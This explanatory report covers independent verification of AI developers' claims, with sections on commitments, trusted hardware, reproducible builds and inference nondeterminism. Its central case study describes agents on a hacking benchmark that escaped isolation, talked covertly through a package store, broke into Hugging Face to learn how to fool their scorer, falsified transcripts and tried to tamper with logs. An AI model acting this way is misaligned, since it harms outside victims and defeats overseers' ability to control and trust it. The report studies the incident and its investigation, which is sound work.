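# How outsiders can check claims about an AI system without trusting its developer

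## What it means to check a claim without trusting the developer

Companies that build AI systems make claims about them, such as that a particular model answers customers' questions, that it passed a safety test, or that it was trained on lawfully acquired text. Outsiders can rarely see the evidence for these claims because the developer owns the machines, files and logs. Independent verification tests the claims using evidence that is reliable even if the developer is lying. The outside party doing the testing is the checker, and any file, record or proof it can examine is an audit artefact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and distinguishes it from evaluation, which measures a system's properties.

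A modern AI model is a program together with a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights by repeating a cycle over an enormous amount of data. In each cycle, the program produces an output for an example, and a procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model on a new input to get an output. A customer who types a question into a website sees only the answer, while the developer keeps the weights, the program and the training data.

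### Three checkers

A regulator wants to know whether the developer did what the law, or the developer's own published safety policy, requires. Even with legal powers over the developer, it may see little. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared the access to a model that 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments presume with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. For each of the seven instruments they examined most closely, that access was not enough to check every claim. Evaluators could mostly test a model's behaviour from outside, but checking claims about hidden objectives requires examining its internals. A company can also satisfy the letter of a statute with its own statement, without anyone checking whether the statement is true. Brundage and colleagues point to a conflict of interest,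 because the developer that wants to release a capable model quickly also decides whether the model is too risky to release.

A litigant can get access through a court order, but that access is limited. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. In a July 2026 filing, they said they wanted to learn how much of their journalism OpenAI used for training and how often ChatGPT reproduces it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They could inspect the training data only in a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied. For the chatbot's output, a judge rejected OpenAI's privacy objections and ordered it to hand over 20 million user logs with identifying details removed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). She later added 88 million logs from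 before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

The newspapers allege that OpenAI misled them about what it could search. In September 2024 the company told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The newspapers say that a company witness contradicted this in April 2026, when the court had him questioned a second time, and that OpenAI had been running such searches since before the first of them sued. OpenAI replied that they were trying to rewrite history and avoid proving their case, as MLex reported in *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The public version of the filing redacts the decisive testimony, so readers cannot tell who is right. The motive is easier to see, since *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary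 for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists protection from copyright liability among the reasons a developer may have for keeping its training data secret.

A rival company or country has no statute or court order to rely on. It can use the products that anyone can buy, read what the developer publishes, and look at whatever the developer chooses to show. It may most want to know whether a competitor has really slowed down. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that leaders of several top laboratories have called a collective slowdown potentially desirable, but that none wants to slow down while others race ahead. A developer that kept training in secret while its competitors held back would gain the most.

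In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories so that a slowdown could be checked. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported the objections that evaluators who share an office with the staff may come to share the staff's outlook, and that Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material from the evaluators' findings, though it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. A rival would then have to trust the evaluators and the redactions as well as the laboratory.

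### Distrust runs both ways

The developer also has reasons to be wary of giving outsiders access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that people have inferred a model's design, extracted its training data and trained imitations of it even through an API, the interface that lets outside programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. To the developer, a rival's request to check a model looks much like a request to copy it. A litigant wants a damaging finding and may keep searching until it has one.

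Bucknall and colleagues describe the problem in set notation. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires. If the two sets overlap (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. It becomes mutual if the owner also requires something that the evaluator wants to keep private (P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅). Test questions are the standard example. An evaluator who runs a secret test through the developer's own API reveals the questions to the developer. If the developer then trains the next model on them, that model's score on the test is worthless.

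So good evidence has to convince someone who trusts neither party, such as a judge or a court-appointed expert. This also protects honest developers, because if a developer signs every answer its model gives, an opponent cannot invent a shocking answer and pass it off as real. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states may more readily trust a neutral third party not to steal their information, but a third party takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power.

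### Five kinds of claim

Most of what these checkers ask about falls under one of five headings.

| Kind of claim | Example | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | "The large model you paid for answered your question" | The developer served a cheaper one |
| What it did | "The model gave this answer to this input" | The answer came from a different input |
| How it scored on a test | "The model we sell got 92% on this safety test" | A different version took the test |
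| How the developer trained it | "We trained it on this dataset, with this much computing power" | The developer added other data |
| That something did not happen | "We carried out no other training run above the agreed size" | The run is missing from the records |

The first and third rows are both vulnerable to model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one the developer named, tested or committed to. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) observe in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a customer may not notice a cheaper version, because differences in quality are hard to detect by hand. Bucknall and colleagues write that the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best, so a developer could be tempted to show one to the auditors and the other to the public.

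Goyal and colleagues simulated a false claim of the second kind. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes, and had a pretend developer sometimes report the response to a different input. Access to the model's internals made the decisive difference in detecting these false reports. For a routine measurement of bias between two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more. The classifiers were tiny, so the result is at most suggestive for large models, but it indicates that the access a checker needs depends on the claim.

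Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to check. For the other four kinds, a checker can examine a particular thing, such as a file or a log entry, but no single file shows that a secret training run never took place. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest two cannot detect undisclosed training runs, and the third can detect major ones if the developer adequately accounts for its computing power. Only the fourth is meant to catch even fairly small runs hidden by a developer determined to deceive, and Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible in January 2026.

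Many disputes combine several kinds of claim. "This model, trained on these books, wrote this paragraph" is three claims, and separate proofs of each can establish the whole only if they concern the same model. Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked every stage from raw data to final answer.

### Fixing a file so that nobody can swap it

Linking claims to one model starts with identifying its exact file. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. Widely used hashes are 256 bits long, however large the file. There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share one. Balan and colleagues point out that even 257-bit inputs outnumber 256-bit hashes two to one. Hashes still offer protection because two files that share one are hard to find.

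A digital signature links a file to a person or company. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's owner approved exactly this data. A signature is no evidence that the data are true, since a developer can also sign a false log.

A commitment is a published value that fixes secret data without revealing them. Suppose a developer submits a model for safety testing on 1 March, with its weights in file A. The developer picks a long random number r, hashes the number and the file together, and publishes the result, c = H(r, A), under its signature. In June customers complain, and a regulator demands the weights that the testers examined. The developer instead hands over B, a better-behaved file it now has. The regulator asks for r, computes H(r, B) and finds that the result does not match c. To pass, the developer would need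 another number r′ for which H(r′, B) = c, and finding one is impractical if the hash function is secure.

Cryptographers call this property binding. The random number provides the other property, hiding. If the developer hashed a test score from 0 to 100 without the random number and published the result, anybody could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

The regulator has caught the swap, but c does not show that the developer was using file A to answer customers in June. The developer could also have published a second commitment on 1 March, to a different file, planning to open whichever suited it later. To rule that out, the regulator needs to know about every commitment the developer made.

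### Five questions for any piece of evidence

The example generalises. Five questions bring out what an audit artefact is worth, whatever technique produced it.

1. What exactly does the evidence fix? A commitment to the weights fixes the weights. A model's answers also depend on how the developer's software picks each word and on the filters around the model, and a developer can change those without touching the weights.

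2. Who made the record? Usually the developer did. At the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. A log that the developer wrote and signed fixes what the developer said, which is useful for catching it in a later contradiction but does not show that the first version was true.

3. Could anything have been left out? This is the question of completeness of records. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that it replaced millions of the logs they had asked for in the 20 million sample. If that is so, every log in the sample could be genuine and the sample could still mislead.

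4. Whom must the checker still trust? Some processors have an enclave, a protected area that shields code and data from the machine's operator, and can sign a statement about the software running inside it. That reduces reliance on the developer, but *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the checker must then trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and the way they manage their keys. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs, rests mainly on mathematics. Balan and colleagues add that some versions need a trusted party to generate the starting data.

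5. Can a stranger repeat the check, and at what cost? Anyone with the file and the random number can recompute a hash. Few people could repeat an inspection in the San Francisco room. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lowest level and several million dollars a year at the top two. Zero-knowledge proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the inference they vouch for, although *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the gap is closing.

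A method can do well on one question and badly on another. The commitment in the example takes little effort to check and is nearly impossible to forge, but it does not answer the third question.

### A verified computation and a safe system

Suppose a developer proves that the model with the committed weights scored 98% on a safety test. A checker then no longer has to trust the developer's arithmetic or its word about which model it tested. But whether a model with that score is safe depends on what the test measures, and a proof about the computation can't show that.

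Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that conceals a harmful objective during testing leaves the same record of behaviour as a model that never had one. They call assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim. Cryptography and trusted hardware can help make a check reproducible, but even a perfect record would not fix evidence that does not support the claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a particular ability.

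A test can mislead outsiders even when nobody is deliberately concealing anything. Krywko describes an experiment at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, in which researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. A verified test score might therefore describe how a model behaves with testers better than how it behaves with the public.

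Looking inside the model may narrow this gap. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is strong evidence that the detectors work on the kinds of deception in the experiment, but weaker evidence that they would work on kinds nobody has thought to test. The detectors also required access to the model's internals, which independent checkers seldom get.

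People can settle some factual disputes about an AI system without deciding whether it is dangerous. For example, a verified record of OpenAI's training data could show whether the company copied particular articles into it.

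## What investigators could and could not check in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, sometimes for days, by issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. Much of the evidence about what these agents did, and nearly all the evidence about why, was on OpenAI's machines.

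In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was measuring how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and a research model it never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Of these tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Agents stuck on hard tasks looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages, and reached the internet through the same store. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

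Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July. So a checker has to consider that a developer may not know what its system did, as well as that it may be lying.

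### Hugging Face's own records

Hugging Face, the victim, had evidence that OpenAI had neither written nor selected. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines.

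*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later summary that puts the count at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents had left on a hijacked machine belonging to neither company, and matched them against its own platform's logs. Comparing the two sets of logs provides a partial check on both, but the count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

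Investigators could not identify the model from these records. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial or an open-weight model. OpenAI made the link when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account, and the network name of OpenAI's package store, during its own investigation.

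There is good evidence of who did it, because the two companies collected their records separately, the details matched, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to claim an attack it had not made. The extent of the damage is harder for a third party to check. Hugging Face says the intruders reached only five datasets of customer content, but it had just lost control of its servers and had reason to want that number to be small.

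### The terms of the inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them on contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under in some detail.

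The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits, instead of the single two-day visit originally planned. They were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which went on until 19 July.

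The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, which is probably where a regulator would start. OpenAI discloses, for example, that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, and that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. This disclosure is more believable because it reflects badly on OpenAI, but the three investigators had no mandate to look for similar episodes.

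The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff fetched it. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. In return, Wijk and colleagues could always describe the terms of the engagement and state at the top of the report whether the redactions mattered. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators, rather than OpenAI, on this point. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version,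 so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's API. It used about $400,000 worth, largely to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the evidence.

METR had already published a list of what it thought such an inquiry needed. According to The Decoder, the list includes running all the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour, getting complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. From that list, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts.

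### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators worked from two kinds of record. The first was a copy that OpenAI made of the message board on 20 July. About 1.2 million of its entries carried the prefix that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The investigators' dataset excluded the other 18.8 million entries. The investigators examined those with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

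The second kind was transcripts, each a record of one agent's run, including its commands, their results, and its chain of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons towards its next step). Many were millions of tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for keywords linked to particular steps in the break-in. The published report gives only part of the keyword list. This method requires knowing beforehand which events were important, so the selection could leave out an event that OpenAI had missed.

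To test the selection of transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them among the 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise on a larger sample, which included about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for failed searches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts the investigators had studied covered roughly 30% of the activity relevant to the attack.

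The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, offering to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap plainly, and OpenAI had chosen that option. After they submitted a draft describing the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. It selected every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the message board's address followed by the agents' prefix. Of these, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

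An outsider can see what a rule like that would include and miss without relying on OpenAI's judgement about which events mattered. But OpenAI ran the search on transcripts that nobody else could inspect.

### Tracing messages back to their authors

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the tracing test with another 100 random messages. This time they traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had written them. They traced six more to an agent, or to a script it had left running, but could not find the action. They could not trace the remaining message at all.

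Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this a little less firmly than their wording suggests. If the true figure were exactly 95%, a random sample of 100 messages would still contain at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time. Wijk and colleagues also estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, because some stop early and others lost stretches when the agent's working environment reset. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 86% to 97% for that estimate. A separate estimate, based on the length of the resets, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with the transcripts containing a bit over 90%.

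The test compares OpenAI's message board with OpenAI's own transcripts, so it would expose a developer that handed over the full board but held back transcripts. If somebody had removed both a message and the transcript of the agent that wrote it, the test could not sample that message, and the score would not change. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but a litigant who suspected it could not use the score of 93 to find out.

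Tampering by the agents themselves is a more realistic worry. By 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the board, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they could not rule it out and had no transcripts from those last days. A log built so that outsiders can detect later changes would have reduced this doubt.

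The agents also communicated on other parts of the package store and on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages within the package store. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they had seen but did not examine it carefully.

Agents had falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were all small and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that better ones would have been harder to notice. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of redactions.

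### Rebuilding the clock

The investigators needed to know when each action happened to tell which agent did something first. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions within the time and computing power available.

The investigators worked them out from clues. Now and then an agent happened to see the real time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date. Suppose an agent saw the time t<sub>a</sub> at step a of its transcript and t<sub>b</sub> at step b. For a step k between them, the estimate is

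t<sub>k</sub> = t<sub>a</sub> + (t<sub>b</sub> − t<sub>a</sub>) × (k − a) / (b − a).

If the clock showed 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 300, the formula assigns 14:05 to step 250. It treats every step as equally long, so a single slow command can make the estimated time wrong.

They tested the method in two ways. First, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the true time, repeating this about 139,000 times. Half the errors were under about 12 seconds and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters and the estimates are most accurate inside a cluster.

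For the second test, the investigators picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. The agent had seen a clock at ten of them, and the extracted times for those were within a few seconds of OpenAI's. The other ten times were estimates from the formula, and they were within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but the investigators chose the actions, so OpenAI could not have offered them only the easy ones. The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI for the exact times.

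The rebuilt chronology also agrees with the other published accounts. The investigators put the first successful theft of files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI gives 04:38. They put the first command that an agent ran on those servers at around 16:00, and OpenAI gives 16:07. This agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the investigators took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI's report drew in part on the investigators' work.

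### Analysis by one of the models involved

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with one copy of the model directing many others. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they then checked what they could by hand.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues report that it made mistakes they did not catch for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data from an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. They never caught the model lying about the evidence,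 but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

This matters most for findings that something did not happen. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that had done so. Other searches found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people rather than automated checks. These results are useful for judging what was typical, but the investigators say the searches could have missed a few much more serious cases.

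The METR team ran into OpenAI's security filters at first, just as Hugging Face had run into filters on the commercial models it tried. OpenAI switched its filters off for METR, but it would have less reason to do that for an opponent. Hugging Face had used a model that OpenAI neither made nor controlled, and any checker with enough hardware could do the same.

### Where the accounts disagree

The reports differ most over motive. Hugging Face inferred from the actions it could see that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, and OpenAI describes the attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues instead say that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the benchmark's scoring program would also check their method. By this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

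The METR account is more convincing because it rests on the agents' reasoning at the time and explains why they kept going after they had the answers. Hugging Face could not have reached this account alone, because its records showed the agents' commands and OpenAI held the record of their reasoning. However, a chain of thought is only what the model wrote, and may not be the whole cause of its actions.

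The two reports also differ on smaller points. OpenAI says that on 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, while the METR report says it quickly found two. OpenAI also says that none of the agents' tampering that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found tampering in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI had not observed those cases. Neither report resolves this, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both were published on 26 August.

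Forlini compared the documents and found OpenAI's notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's was almost all text and left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents. The investigators do summarise the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

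### Validation and precedent

OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to "validate key findings". OpenAI does not say which findings those were or what records CrowdStrike examined, and its report also describes the firm as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. On 2 September, a week after the report appeared, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an expanded commercial partnership with OpenAI. The deal does not show that the validation was careless, but an opponent has little reason to give it any weight when CrowdStrike does business with OpenAI and there is no published account of what it did. A sceptic can weigh the METR report because it contains the methods, the error rates and a long list of what went wrong.

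Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still running, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, greatly raised the limits on how fast they could analyse them, and made staff available during a very busy month. The improvement in the data partly supports their view. They found a serious gap in the data and reported it in their draft, and OpenAI confirmed it with a larger sample and then mostly closed it.

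One critic replied that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents in the United States, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it. The investigators concede part of this criticism. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they write that they were conscious that they might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. This affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

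Both sides have a case, because they are asking for different things. The inquiry worked well as a way for a willing company to learn what its agents did and to tell the public more than it would have alone, but it is a poor model for a dispute. OpenAI chose the dates, ran the searches, supplied the exact times and could have declined the second and third visits. A hostile party would need a subpoena or a court order to get as far as the investigators did, and would still have the same doubts about what the records left out.

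| Finding | Who supplied the record | Could a hostile party repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, partly from logs the agents left on a third party's machine; OpenAI's transcripts agree | Yes, with Hugging Face's cooperation and without OpenAI's |
| The agents were OpenAI's | Both companies, whose separate records matched | Partly: Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's details with its own; anyone else would need both sets |
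| The intruders reached only five datasets of customer content | Hugging Face | No, unless Hugging Face opened its logs |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | OpenAI | No |
| The transcripts hold a bit over 90% of the board's activity | OpenAI, for both the board and the transcripts | No; even with access, the test would miss anything absent from both |
| Most of the rebuilt times are right to within minutes | OpenAI, including the 20 exact times | No |
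| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | OpenAI; GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading | No, beyond the passages that OpenAI allowed into print |
| OpenAI never intended to release the research model | OpenAI's statement | No |
| CrowdStrike validated OpenAI's key findings | OpenAI's statement | No |

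## Rebuilding the software and re-running the model

The simplest way to check a computation is to do it again and compare the results. In the Hugging Face case, nobody outside OpenAI could do this because the company had restricted access to the research model behind most of the attacking agents. A checker with the materials can rebuild the software from its source code to see whether it is the program the developer says it is, and re-run the model to see whether it gives the answer the developer reported.

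### Rebuilding a program from its source

Programmers write source code, which other people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. Binaries are very hard to read. A company could publish harmless source code and distribute a binary made from something else. An intruder on the company's build machine could also substitute a different binary without the company knowing.

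Reproducible builds make such a swap visible. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, gives the definition: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical program. Levsen works on this for Debian, a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of separate packages. An independent rebuild of one package goes like this:

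1. Debian's build machine compiles the package and saves a file that records the build environment, including the versions of the tools it used.
2. The rebuilder downloads the source code and that file, and sets up an isolated environment with the same versions.
3. The rebuilder compiles the source code there.
4. The rebuilder compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. If a single bit differs, the rebuild has failed.

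When a rebuilt program doesn't match the original, tampering is rarely the cause. The most common cause is a timestamp, because a program that stores its compilation date differs each time it is compiled. Some programs store the name of the folder in which the compiler ran, and others contain files in whatever order the disk listed them. These differences don't change what the program does, but if most comparisons fail for harmless reasons, a failure caused by a backdoor is easy to miss. Volunteers have therefore spent more than a decade removing the harmless differences, and Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs.

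In May 2026 the project's rebuilding service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release, and 512 source packages had failures. It could reproduce only 82.7% of the security updates to the current release, although just 15 source packages had failures. This service repeats Debian's own build process as closely as possible. A separate service deliberately varies the conditions to find new causes of differences between builds.

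Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages that fail this check from the version it is preparing for release. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) added that maintainers could request exceptions. The headline *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) slightly overstates the rule, because older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. The Debian Wiki still calls it "a stretch to say that Debian is reproducible".

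Someone independent also has to rebuild the software. Levsen knew of five or six servers that rebuild Debian packages and asked for more, so that users would not have to trust him alone. One honest rebuilder can expose a bad package, but only if users hear about the mismatch.

### When the compiler is the problem

Two people can build identical binaries that are both compromised. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers normally compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson described a compiler binary with two hidden behaviours. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a compiler, it copied both hidden behaviours into the new one. The attacker could then remove every trace from the source code, and each new generation of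 the compiler would still have both behaviours. Everyone who rebuilt the password program with that compiler would get the same compromised binary, and their hashes would match.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. His method uses a second, unrelated compiler (T) alongside the suspect compiler (A) and its public source code (S).

The checker first compiles S with T to produce a compiler X. T translates source code in its own way, so the bits of X will differ from those of A, but if A is a faithful translation of S, the two should behave identically. The checker then compiles S with X to produce Y. If A is faithful to S and was compiled from S by a faithful copy of itself, Y must match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden behaviour that T does not pass on, Y will lack that behaviour and will not match A.

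T can have other flaws as long as it is free of the same trick, so an attacker would need to compromise both compilers in matching ways. The method also depends on reproducible builds, because a stray timestamp in Y would make the comparison fail. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

AI software is harder to check because most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia, which keeps much of its compiler's source code secret. Without that code, outsiders can't perform Wheeler's test on the compiler.

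### Which parts of an AI service outsiders can rebuild

The serving code is ordinary software that loads the weights, takes in users' requests and returns the answers. Anyone can download and rebuild vLLM or SGLang, two popular open-source examples, but both use Nvidia libraries that outsiders receive only as binaries. A checker can record the hashes of those libraries but has to trust Nvidia about their contents. Large developers also tend to keep their serving code secret, so a regulator would need the source code, or a third party who could see it.

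An enclave's image, the package of software that the enclave loads, is a good candidate for rebuilding because developers can keep it small. Remote attestation gives the checker a hash of the software in the enclave, and the checker can see whether rebuilding the image from readable source code produces the same hash. If a developer also supplies the program that verifies its signatures and proofs, checkers should be able to rebuild that program too, because a rigged copy could approve anything.

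Rebuilding a model's weights would mean repeating its training, with all the data and a similar amount of computing power. Even then, the weights might not match exactly, because some common training operations add numbers in an unpredictable order, which affects rounding. A checker usually has to rely on a hash of the weights instead, which does not show how the developer produced them.

### Why the same question can get different answers

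A checker who has the weights can re-run the model on the same input. To choose each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software either picks the token with the highest score or picks partly at random. A checker who knows the seed, the number from which the software generates the random picks, can repeat them, but the arithmetic that produces the scores is harder to repeat.

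Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 again gives 1230.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the first step gives 8, and 1238 rounds to 1240.

The exact answer is 1238, and the order of addition determines which wrong answer results. In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when the lab added them in thousands of random orders.

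A GPU adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and it splits them into groups so that many parts of the chip can work at once. For speed, a server also processes several users' requests together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in answers to the batch size, which changes how the software groups the products. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the same time.

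The numerical difference is tiny, but it can decide which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and all the text after that token may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The software always took the highest-scoring token but still produced 80 different outputs, so a checker who demanded an exact match would have accused an honest provider.

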